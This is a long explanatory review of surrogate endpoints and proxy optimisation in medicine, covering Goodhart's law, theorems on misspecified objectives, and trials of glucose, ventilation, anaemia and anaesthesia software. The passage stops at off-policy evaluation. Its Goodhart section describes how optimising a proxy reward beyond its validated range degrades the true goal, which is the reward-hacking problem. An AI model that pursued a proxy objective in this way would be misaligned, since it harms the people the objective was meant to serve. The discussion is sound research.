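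The paradox can occur even when the drug is not toxic. Suppose another 100 patients would all survive without treatment. A new drug turns a bad proxy into a good one in 70 of them, but their survival does not depend on the proxy. Ten others do depend on it, and they die because the drug turns their good proxy into a bad one. The remaining 20 have a good proxy either way and survive. Ten people die even though a good proxy can only help and the number of patients with one rises from 30 to 90. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) identifies this mismatch between the people whose proxy improves and the people who need it to improve as a cause of the paradox, alongside side effects and confounding.

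Statisticians have looked for ways to rule out the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes criteria that researchers can test using only observed data.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must be associated with better outcomes in both treated and untreated patients, the treatment must shift the surrogate's whole distribution upwards, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Both drugs above fail the last condition.

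Prentice's criteria are hard to apply. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few treatments act through a single measurable quantity. A small trial may also miss a treatment effect that the surrogate does not capture, so the surrogate appears to meet the criteria. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that even meeting the criteria does not prove cause and effect, because the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes that the model leaves out. A surrogate may also meet the criteria for one treatment but not another.

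### Goodhart's law and stronger optimisation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when governments used them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Haemoglobin is a fair medical example. It helped doctors predict a patient's prospects when it varied with the severity of disease, but became a weaker predictor once they were raising it with a drug.

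A simple dose model shows what stronger optimisation adds. Suppose that each unit of dose a raises the proxy by one unit, and that the gain in health is:

health gain = a − 0.1a²

The first term is the benefit, and the second is a harm that grows with the square of the dose.

| Dose a | Rise in proxy | Gain in health |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
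| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

Health is best at a dose of 5. At 10 the patient is no better off than without treatment, and at 12 they are worse off, even though the proxy keeps rising as the dose increases.

Suppose that researchers have records only for doses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between proxy and health in those records is 0.98, which looks like excellent evidence for the proxy. Software that maximises the proxy but can't go above a dose of 4 achieves a health gain of 2.4, almost the best possible. If its designers raise the limit to 12, the same software makes the patient worse.

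A controller with a fixed target is safer than software that maximises the proxy, because it stops raising the dose once it reaches the target. If the target is a rise of 5, the controller settles on the best dose however powerful it is. But this depends on how the patient responds. If someone's proxy rises by only half a unit per unit of dose, the controller must raise the dose to 10 to reach the target, and if the harm depends on the dose, the patient gains nothing. A rule that raises treatment until the proxy reaches its target therefore gives the most treatment to the people who respond least, and the integral term in a PID controller does this automatically. Later analyses of ACCORD and CHOIR point to this kind of problem.

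*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post by researchers about their paper of the same name, explains geometrically why the risk grows with optimisation. The researchers represent every possible policy as a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function as a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid, which represents a limit on what any policy can do, and has to turn to follow it. After the turn, the proxy still rises but the true reward may fall. Each further face forces another turn, and the researchers show that a harmful turn becomes more likely as the path continues.

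The researchers propose stopping optimisation at the last point where the true reward cannot be falling. This requires a known limit on the angle between the two rewards, and they accept that stopping then can lose much of the benefit. A reader of the post objected that the angle does not capture the main problem. If a proxy is never wrong by more than some amount ε, the policy that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the true best, so small errors everywhere do little damage. Proxies usually fail because they are accurate in familiar conditions and badly wrong elsewhere. In the dose model, for example, a straight line fitted to the five recorded doses is off by at most 0.2 within their range, but at a dose of 12 it predicts a health gain of 7.4, which is 9.8 too high.

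### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an objective covers only some of the things a person values. It describes the world by L attributes, only J of which are included in the objective. The person wants more of every attribute, but each one uses up a limited resource, so they can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

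Their first result is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were any higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

The main theorem gives conditions under which optimising a proxy eventually makes the person worse off than any given level. The objective must stay fixed, the system must pursue it fully, and at least one attribute missing from it must be able to fall far enough. The last condition, compactness, means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it increases, under some further technical conditions. The result applies whichever J attributes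 the proxy includes and whichever algorithm optimises it.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where the true value is x + y and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Neither attribute can go below zero. In diabetes, x could be glucose control and y everything else that matters to the patient. A system that maximises x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25. This is much worse for a patient who started with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better for one who started with 2 of each. Neth uses such cases to show that the theorem doesn't guarantee harm, since a lower limit on the omitted attribute can prevent it. Neth also points out that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail under such measures too.

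Neth's replacement condition is easier to check against medicine. It requires that some attribute missing from the objective is above its minimum now, and that any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Suppose an objective rewards low glucose and omits freedom from hypoglycaemia. Constant severe hypoglycaemia would be worse than untreated high glucose for almost anyone, so the condition holds, and pursuing that objective to the end would do harm. An insulin pump does not pursue it to the end, because the pump has a target and a limited dose, and its designers included a penalty for low glucose in the cost function. The theorem applies better to what they left out, such as the weight that people gained in the largest trial of automated insulin in type 2 diabetes. Even there, it requires a trade-off between glucose control and weight, which the trial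 did not establish.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the result. The system can hold constant the attributes missing from its objective, or people can regularly revise the objective to cover whatever currently matters most, if the system changes things slowly enough for them to keep up. Neth replies that both remedies work only if people can measure everything they value, and that people use proxies because they cannot.

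### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand where optimising a proxy will start to do harm. They define the error as the proxy minus the true goal. According to the mathematical results they rely on, if very large errors are more common than very large true benefits, the options with the highest proxy scores will mostly be those with the largest errors, and selecting more strictly by proxy score makes things worse. Finding out whether this is so would require a mathematical description of the true goal, and anyone who had one would not need a proxy. They conclude that developers should limit optimisation in principle, for example by stopping early to leave a safety margin.

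Maier and colleagues' argument is about general-purpose AI, whose true goal is something as vague as satisfying human preferences. Medicine has an advantage because researchers can count deaths and strokes, even if no controller can wait for those outcomes. The CHOIR trial assigned patients to one of two haemoglobin targets and found that the higher one caused harm, so the breaking point lay somewhere between them. That finding came too late for the patients assigned to the higher target, and it applies to only one drug and one kind of patient. Maier and colleagues are right that the proxy alone can't reveal the breaking point, but their argument is too pessimistic for medicine, where researchers can run randomised trials.

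Three works qualify the case against optimising proxies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a correlation between a proxy and the true goal does not justify maximising the proxy, but notes that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which holds that for any amount of information about the true goal, however small, some proxy carrying that much information improves on the present situation if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The theorem provides no method for finding that proxy or setting that limit. Neth (2026) argues against proxy optimisation on the whole, but grants that it can do good in the short run and that using proxies may be fine "if you don't optimize too hard".

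The case against optimising a proxy without limit is much stronger than the case against using proxies at all. In the DCCT, doctors helped protect patients' sight by controlling a proxy, blood glucose. Waiting until patients lost their sight before checking their glucose would do far more harm.

Neth's preferred safeguard is to monitor what happens and stop if things get worse. ACCORD's investigators were able to do this because they had more than 10,000 patients, a comparison group and a record of every death. They detected one extra death in about every hundred people over 3.5 years. A hospital that uses dosing software on a few hundred patients could not realistically detect a difference of that size.

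### Validating a surrogate across trials

Buyse and colleagues separate two easily confused questions: whether patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second takes several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Statisticians plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other, and fit a line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. It runs from 0, where effects on the surrogate don't predict effects on the outcome, to 1, where they predict them perfectly.

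Breast cancer patients who have drug treatment before surgery are said to have a pathological complete response if the surgeon then finds no remaining invasive cancer. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). But drugs that produced more complete responses did not predictably keep more patients free of relapse. Across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

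Disease-free survival was a far better surrogate for overall survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, where treatment targets a protein on the tumour. Its R² was 0.85 across eight trials with 21,480 patients. A fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, but it took about 13 years for a fifth to die, so a valid surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

A proxy's high R² may not last. In ten early trials in advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed or the patient died had an R² of 0.98 for survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. To explain the drop, Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of effective treatments that patients could receive after the cancer progressed.

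They think the most important reason for such failures is that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients without a complete response get stronger treatment after surgery, they may catch up with the rest, and the difference in survival disappears. This matters a great deal for closed-loop systems, which change the treatment every time they measure the proxy. Trials of fixed drug doses may be of little use for predicting how the same proxy will perform when a controller acts on it every few minutes.

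Statisticians can also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts a benefit. If each unit of improvement predicts two fewer deaths per hundred patients, and the prediction could be off by three deaths either way, the threshold is 1.5 units. This method needs several earlier trials. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, address the harder case where there is only one. They vary the relationship between surrogate and outcome from the earlier study in many ways and calculate how often the treatment in the new study would be harmful. If small changes to the relationship would make the treatment harmful, the surrogate result gives little reassurance. The analyst still has to judge how large a change is plausible, because this cannot be determined from the earlier study's data.

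Treatments that improve the same surrogate can have opposite effects on health, as two treatments that lower blood glucose show. Hsiao and colleagues recount that the FDA first approved the type 2 diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and later results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. Its effect on HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, was modest and deaths began to fall within months, so most of the benefit probably came from something other than lower glucose. The intensive treatment in the ACCORD trial lowered HbA1c further but increased deaths, so ranking the two treatments by HbA1c would have favoured the more harmful one.

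Few decision-makers ask for this kind of evidence. A task force of ISPOR, a society for health economics, reported in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* that companies rarely validate their surrogates rigorously in submissions to health technology assessment agencies, although suitable methods exist.

A proxy is also validated only for the range of treatment and the kinds of patients that the trials tested. The DCCT supports lowering HbA1c from about 9% to about 7% in young people with type 1 diabetes, but not using a controller to hold glucose lower than any DCCT doctor could, or to treat other kinds of patients, such as the critically ill adults in the NICE-SUGAR trial of tight glucose control. Better control technology lets systems reach proxy values at which no trial has yet measured health outcomes.

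## Trials of software that reached its target

In ACCORD, CHOIR and TREAT, doctors adjusted the drugs. Other trials have tested software that set or advised on doses. These trials also recorded deaths, days on a ventilator or memory loss, in addition to the proxy measure. Few such trials exist, mainly because they need so many patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to compare average glucose in two groups of equal size. The number of patients they need in each group is roughly:

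n = 15.7 × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The 15.7 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists and 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. To detect a difference of 33 mg/dL when σ is 30, researchers need 15.7 × 900 ÷ 1,089, or about 13 patients in each group.

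For deaths, the formula uses p₁ and p₂, the share of patients who die in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a fall in deaths from 25% to 23%, researchers need 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0004, or about 7,150 patients in each group. That is 550 times as many as they need for glucose. A hospital with 600 suitable patients a year would take almost 24 years to enrol both groups.

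Two fewer deaths per hundred patients would be a substantial benefit, but a trial with a few hundred patients would very probably miss it.

### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Severe illness raises blood glucose even in people without diabetes, and patients with high glucose are more likely to die. In 2001, a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, reported a trial of intensive insulin treatment in 1,548 surgical patients. Of those given intensive treatment, 4.6% died, compared with 8% of those given conventional treatment, according to The Bottom Line's *TGC-Fast*, a review of a later trial. Many professional bodies then recommended tight glucose control, although a second Leuven trial, in medical patients, did not show a clear reduction in deaths.

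*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators, 2009) reports on the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested tight glucose control in 42 hospitals. The 6,104 patients were adults expected to need at least three days of intensive care. Half had a glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL. For the rest, staff gave insulin only if glucose rose above 180 mg/dL, and reduced and then stopped it if glucose fell below 144. Average glucose was 115 mg/dL in the tight-control group, slightly above the target range, and 144 in the other group.

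After 90 days, 829 patients (27.5%) in the tight-control group had died, compared with 751 (24.9%) in the conventional group (odds ratio 1.14, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). That is about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. At 28 days the gap was smaller, 22.3% against 20.8%, and could have been due to chance, so the harm might not have shown up in a shorter trial. Tight control did not shorten stays in intensive care or reduce bloodstream infections.

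Researchers in France then tested tight glucose control with bedside software in the CGAO-REA trial, which enrolled 2,684 patients in 34 intensive care units. The software used a proportional-integral controller, a PID controller without the term for the rate of change. It advised nurses on the insulin rate and on when to measure glucose again. Its target was 80 to 110 mg/dL. For the comparison group, each unit used its usual method with a limit of 180 mg/dL.

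By day 90, 32.3% of the software group and 34.1% of the comparison group had died. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 5.4 percentage points fewer deaths with the software to 1.8 points more. NICE-SUGAR's interval was 0.4 to 4.8 points more deaths with tight control, so both trials are compatible with a small increase in deaths. The French researchers had planned for 6,422 patients, but after an interim analysis their monitoring board advised them to enrol 10,606. They stopped the trial because that would have taken about ten years.

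The largest of these trials, TGC-Fast (2023), enrolled 9,230 patients in three Belgian hospitals. In the tight-control group, nurses followed a program called LOGIC-Insulin with a glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL. In the liberal group, they started insulin only if glucose exceeded 215 mg/dL twice in a row, then aimed for 180 to 215. Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dL with tight control and 140 with liberal control.

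Patients in the two groups needed intensive care for the same length of time (hazard ratio for leaving alive sooner 1.00, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04). At 90 days, 10.5% of the tight-control group and 10.1% of the liberal group had died (relative risk 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

Tight control showed some signs of benefiting the kidneys. Severe acute kidney injury occurred in 7.2% of patients with tight control and 8.6% with liberal control, and fewer patients in the tight-control group started dialysis or similar treatment. However, the investigators compared many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely. The reviewer for The Bottom Line regards the kidney results as a hypothesis to test in another trial and intends to keep aiming for glucose below 180 mg/dL.

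### Separating the software from the target

A new target and new software can each affect patients. To measure both effects, researchers would need four groups, with the tight and loose targets each tested with and without the software. None of these trials had all four. In NICE-SUGAR, staff in both groups followed dosing algorithms on the same secure website, so the trial tested only the target. CGAO-REA and TGC-Fast changed the target and the dosing method together.

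*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports the LOGIC-2 trial, which randomly assigned 1,550 patients in three hospitals to insulin dosing by the LOGIC-Insulin software or by trained nurses. The trial isolated the effect of the software because each hospital used the same blood glucose target for both groups, 80 to 110 mg/dL in two hospitals and 90 to 145 mg/dL in the third.

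Glucose was in the target range for a median of 67% of the time with the software and 47% with nurses alone. The software helped most where nurses had less practice at tight control. In Leuven, where the software was developed, average glucose was 106 mg/dL with the software and 109 without it. In Amsterdam, it was 134 with the software and 150 without.

At 90 days, 91 of the 777 patients in the software group and 89 of the 773 in the nurse group had died. The true difference in death rates could still be about 3 percentage points in either direction. The trial was designed to detect a rise in time in range from 45% to 50%, not a difference in deaths. The researchers had calculated that they needed 707 patients per group to detect that rise with 90% power.

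| Trial | Glucose target | Dosing method | Severe hypoglycaemia | Deaths at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE-SUGAR | Tight v conventional | Web algorithms in both groups | 6.8% v 0.5% | 27.5% v 24.9% |
| CGAO-REA | Tight v conventional | Software v usual method | 13.2% v 6.2% | 32.3% v 34.1% |
| TGC-Fast | Tight v liberal | Software v nurses | 1.0% v 0.7% | 10.5% v 10.1% |
| LOGIC-2 | Same in both groups | Software v nurses | 0.9% v 1.2% | 11.7% v 11.5% |

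TGC-Fast's result may mean that neither the tight target nor the software had much effect on these patients' survival. A harmful target and beneficial software could also have cancelled each other out, but that explanation is more complicated. In LOGIC-2, the software brought no visible reduction in deaths or time in hospital, which makes a large benefit from it unlikely.

Software seems to affect how safely staff can reach a tight target. LOGIC-Insulin and the French program had the same target glucose range, but severe hypoglycaemia was 13 times as common in CGAO-REA's tight-control group as in TGC-Fast's. According to the TGC-Fast protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, LOGIC-Insulin accounts for changes in feeding and for drugs such as steroids. The French program did not account for all the glucose patients received, and nurses took two-thirds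 of their measurements later than it advised. The French patients were also more seriously ill, which probably made their glucose harder to control, so the programs may not explain the whole difference.

The software also created work. In LOGIC-2, nurses using it measured glucose about ten times a day, compared with eight times without it.

### Hypoglycaemia and feeding as explanations

Severe hypoglycaemia, the obvious explanation for the extra deaths in NICE-SUGAR, seems unlikely to account for all of them. It was defined as a blood glucose reading of 40 mg/dL or less, and occurred in 206 patients with tight control and 15 with conventional control. There were 78 more deaths in the tight-control group, so severe hypoglycaemia would have had to kill about 41% of the 191 additional patients who had it. The investigators reported no lasting effects from these episodes, although milder episodes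 may also have done harm.

CGAO-REA also suggests that hypoglycaemia is not the whole explanation. Rates of severe hypoglycaemia in its two groups differed by 7.0 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.3 in NICE-SUGAR, but deaths did not rise. The evidence is weak because the trial stopped early and its confidence interval for deaths is wide.

The causes of death in NICE-SUGAR suggest that the heart and circulation were involved. There were 345 cardiovascular deaths with tight control and 269 with conventional control, and this difference of 76 accounts for almost all of the excess deaths. The tight-control group received about 50 units of insulin a day, compared with 17 in the other group. The NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators suggested that lowering glucose with insulin might harm the cardiovascular system, but they had not designed the trial to test this. Hypoglycaemia can also disturb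 the heart's rhythm, so the two explanations overlap.

Feeding may explain why the first Leuven trial found a benefit. Its patients received many calories through a vein, which raises blood glucose, so tight control may have protected them from an effect of the feeding. In NICE-SUGAR, patients received about 70% of their calories through the gut and only 19% from intravenous feeding. The trial's figures therefore don't support The Bottom Line, which lists early intravenous feeding as a criticism of NICE-SUGAR too.

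TGC-Fast largely avoided both problems. Doctors withheld intravenous feeding for the first week in both groups, and the software kept severe hypoglycaemia to 1.0%. Under these conditions, tight control did not improve survival. The first Leuven trial's result corresponds to a relative risk of death of about 0.58, far below TGC-Fast's interval of 0.92 to 1.17, so tight control is very unlikely to have such a large benefit in patients fed this way.

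The evidence that tight control is now harmless is weaker. NICE-SUGAR's relative risk was about 1.10, well inside TGC-Fast's interval. TGC-Fast is therefore compatible with the same proportional increase in deaths, although this would mean fewer extra deaths because its patients were at much lower risk of dying. These results give hospitals little reason to buy software to reach 80 to 110 mg/dL. The software may still be useful for avoiding extremes at a looser target. In LOGIC-2, it improved a score that penalises both high and low glucose. The improvement was larger at Amsterdam's target of 90 to 145 mg/dL than at the tighter target, although Amsterdam had fewer patients.

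### Automated ventilation

The ACTiVE trial tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, the ventilator mode that adjusts breathing, oxygen and pressure by itself. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults in seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Staff connected patients to the assigned type of ventilation within about an hour of starting treatment.

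The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days out of the first 28 that a patient was alive and breathing without the ventilator. Patients who died by day 28 scored zero. The investigators had calculated that about 1,200 patients would be enough to detect an average gain of 1.5 days. The median was 16.7 days with automation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, a difference that could be due to chance.

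Automation had no clear effect on either part of this measure. By day 28, 37.2% of patients with automation and 36.5% of those without it had died. Survivors with automation spent an average of 0.7 days longer on the ventilator (confidence interval 0 to 1.4 days). The trial therefore provides no evidence that automation gets patients off the ventilator sooner.

Ventilation quality did improve. The investigators sorted ventilator settings and measurements into zones from favourable to critical. The Bottom Line reports that the odds of being in a better zone were 50% higher with automation. Most of the gap came from the critical zone, where the figures were 26.9% with automation and 45.0% without. Only 13% of patients (about 156) had enough data for this analysis, and they may not have been typical. The zone boundaries were also partly a matter of judgement.

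The data on low blood oxygen give some support to the quality result. Severe hypoxaemia, a dangerously low level of oxygen in arterial blood, occurred in 16.0% of patients treated with automation and 21.1% of those treated without it. Fewer patients in the automated group needed rescue treatments, mainly being turned face down to raise their blood oxygen. Neither difference was statistically significant after the investigators corrected for the number of comparisons.

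The comparison group's excellent care is probably the main reason automation did not improve survival or shorten ventilation. Staff worked in units with a research interest in ventilation. They followed a protocol for breath size and pressure, and checked at least three times a day whether the patient could breathe with less help. Automation had little room to improve on this care, which many hospitals could not match.

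The mix of patients may also have hidden a benefit. About half were on a ventilator because of cardiac arrest or a neurological problem. For many of them, survival depends more on the brain injury than on the lungs, so better ventilator settings could do little to improve it. The investigators found no sign that the effect differed between groups, such as patients with and without cardiac arrest, but a trial of this size can easily miss such differences.

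The investigators randomised 1,514 patients and asked for written consent afterwards, because ventilation is often too urgent to wait. They had to exclude 313 patients for whom they did not obtain consent. This was about a fifth of each group, so the exclusions probably did not create or hide a difference between the groups.

Automation could help more in hospitals with too few trained staff to adjust ventilators promptly. ACTiVE supports this indirectly, since the software did about as well as experts following a strict protocol. But both countries have well-resourced hospitals, where staff can respond quickly if the automated mode fails. A trial in understaffed hospitals would have to show that automation improves on their usual care and that their staff can deal with its failures.

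### Anaemia in dialysis

The Anemia Control Model advises kidney specialists on doses of iron and drugs such as epoetin. Its maker, Fresenius Medical Care, also runs dialysis clinics. *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence* (Cheungpasitporn, Athavale and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 dialysis centres have used the model since 2013.

*Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software chooses a dose. Once a month, a neural network forecasts the patient's haemoglobin for several possible doses. It uses about four months of earlier haemoglobin results and drug doses, along with measures of iron, inflammation and fluid. A reward function then scores each forecast, and the software suggests the dose with the highest score. The doctor can accept or reject it.

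The reward is higher when haemoglobin is within the target range and drug use is low. Suppose the range is 10 to 12 g/dL, and the haemoglobin forecasts for a low, medium and high dose are 10.6, 11.4 and 12.5. The high dose overshoots the range. The low and medium doses both reach it, so the low dose earns the highest reward because it uses less drug. This design is sensible because CHOIR and TREAT found harm at higher haemoglobin targets.

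Garbelli and colleagues used clinic records from 2014 to 2019 to compare patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the software's suggestions with patients at centres without the software. They matched 1,952 pairs by propensity score, which here was the probability, estimated from a patient's recorded characteristics, that a doctor would regularly accept the software's advice for that patient.

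Over the following year, patients had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years with the software, 14% fewer than the 86.7 without it. Survival did not differ clearly (hazard ratio 0.93, P = 0.51), although one year of follow-up was probably too short to show a modest effect on deaths.

The groups still differed in important ways after matching. In the software group, 74.6% of patients received haemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that removes more large waste molecules, compared with 19.5% of the comparison group. A standard measure of how thoroughly dialysis cleans the blood averaged 1.9 in the software group and 1.5 in the comparison group. After Garbelli and colleagues adjusted for this measure, admissions were still 12% lower with the software. They could not adjust for haemodiafiltration, because the centres that used it were largely the ones with the software. Differences between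 the clinics, rather than the way doses were chosen, may therefore explain the lower admissions.

The selection of patients may also have favoured the software. It makes no suggestion for people who have recently missed many dialysis sessions, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than three suggestions from the software group. Patients in the comparison group only needed to have had at least three haemoglobin tests. People who often miss dialysis are likely to need hospital treatment more often, so excluding them from one group would lower its admission rate even if the software had no effect.

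Average haemoglobin during the first six months was almost the same in the matched groups, at 11.3 g/dL with the software and 11.2 without it. If the software did prevent admissions, it must have done so in some other way, such as by keeping haemoglobin steadier or reducing drug doses. Earlier studies of the software found both effects, but this one did not test whether they explained the lower admission rate.

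All the researchers worked for Fresenius, and they acknowledge that an observational study cannot prove cause and effect. The company could get much stronger evidence by introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics first and comparing admissions with those at clinics still waiting for it.

### Depth of anaesthesia

Anaesthetists can monitor how deeply unconscious a patient is with the bispectral index (BIS), a number computed from brain waves. It runs from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake), and the usual target during surgery is 40 to 60. A closed-loop system keeps the index in this range by adjusting the doses of two drugs, propofol for unconsciousness and remifentanil for pain.

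Many older people think less clearly or remember less well after major surgery. Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion of propofol* that a controller might reduce this problem by preventing anaesthesia from becoming too deep and by using less anaesthetic, which may be toxic to the brain.

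*Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion of Propofol* (2021) compared 143 patients whose anaesthesia was managed by a closed-loop controller with 61 whose anaesthetist adjusted the drugs by hand. Both groups had the same BIS target, so the trial tested the controller rather than the target. The controller kept BIS in range 84% of the time, compared with 74% by hand, and gave patients less propofol.

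Within three days of surgery, 13% of the closed-loop group and 16% of the manual group had a cognitive disorder, which the researchers defined as a fall of more than 20% in at least three test scores. The relative risk was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.38 to 1.57, so the controller might have reduced or increased the risk of these disorders by more than half. A trial would need about 2,160 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 16% to 13%.

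Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, tested a more ambitious system, with separate controllers for anaesthetic drugs, intravenous fluids and ventilation, in 90 patients aged 60 or over. The main outcome was the change in score on a 30-point test of memory, attention and language. A week after surgery, the median change was zero with the controllers and a loss of one point with manual care (P = 0.033). Several more specialised tests showed no difference between the groups.

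This result depended on the method of analysis. The groups had slightly different scores before surgery, and people who start with different scores would be expected to change by different amounts. When the researchers adjusted for the starting score, the estimated benefit was 0.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.2 to 1.6). In a reply to critics, *Impact of Closed-loop Anesthesia on Cognitive Function*, they agreed that the adjusted analysis was the most valid and that the controllers may have had no effect.

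Three of the investigators, all experts in closed-loop systems, managed every patient in the automated group, while other anaesthetists managed the comparison group. Any benefit could therefore have come partly from the investigators' skill or attention. Joosten and colleagues acknowledge that even a real one-point difference would probably be too small for a patient to notice in daily life.

Neither trial's main outcome was delirium, a state of acute confusion that often follows surgery in older people. The evidence on delirium comes mainly from trials that compared depths of anaesthesia, and their results conflict. *EEG‐guided anesthetic titration and perioperative cognitive disorders* (Evered, 2025) reported a trial of 515 patients in which 19% had delirium after light anaesthesia and 28% after deep anaesthesia (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.88). But WashU's *Multicenter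 clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia* describes an earlier single-hospital trial in which using brain-wave monitoring to keep anaesthesia light did not prevent delirium. Until researchers know which depth protects patients, they cannot expect a controller to prevent delirium just by holding the index closer to its usual target.

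## Testing a learned treatment policy without treating anyone

A trial large enough to compare death rates can take years, and a bad treatment policy could harm trial participants. Researchers therefore start with off-policy evaluation, which uses existing records to estimate how patients would have done under a new policy. The published results for the AI Clinician and OVISS are estimates of this kind.

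### Patients who happened to follow the policy

The most common method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have advised. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the formula for the policy's estimated value V:

V = (1 ÷ N) × Σ wR

N is the number of patients, R is each patient's total reward and w is the patient's weight. The weight has one factor for each decision:

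w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy gives treatment a in state s, and b(a|s) is the probability that doctors give it. Most learned policies recommend a single dose in each state, so π is 1 for that dose and 0 for all others. If a patient's doctors depart from the policy's advice even once, the product is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate. Each remaining patient gets a weight above 1 to represent similar patients whose doctors chose differently.

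Suppose 10,000 patients each had ten treatment decisions, and doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each decision. The chance of agreement on all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. About 10 of the 10,000 patients would therefore have received the treatment the policy advises every time, and each would have a weight of 1,024 in the estimate. If two of them died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. With 20 decisions per patient, researchers would need more than 10 million patient records to find ten such patients.

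The basic formula can also give impossible answers. Suppose that 14 patients match by chance instead of 10, and that 12 of them survive. The estimated survival rate is 12 × 1,024 ÷ 10,000, or 123%. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wR ÷ Σ w

This gives 12 ÷ 14, or 86%. The weighted estimate is steadier, but it is biased in small samples. Another refinement weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps with glucose, where a reward can follow every dose, but does little for sepsis if the only reward comes at the end of treatment.

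Researchers can check how much data an estimate really uses by calculating the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

Ten patients with equal weights count as ten, but if one has ten times the weight of each of the others, they count as only 3.3.

Gottesman and colleagues tried these methods on a learned sepsis policy, using a simpler count of the patients whose weight was not zero. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients had been treated throughout as the policy advised. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives the doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The estimates were therefore based on a small group of patients with unusually short stays. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to examine the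 weights every time and to evaluate policies that stay close to what doctors already do.

### Filling the gaps with a model

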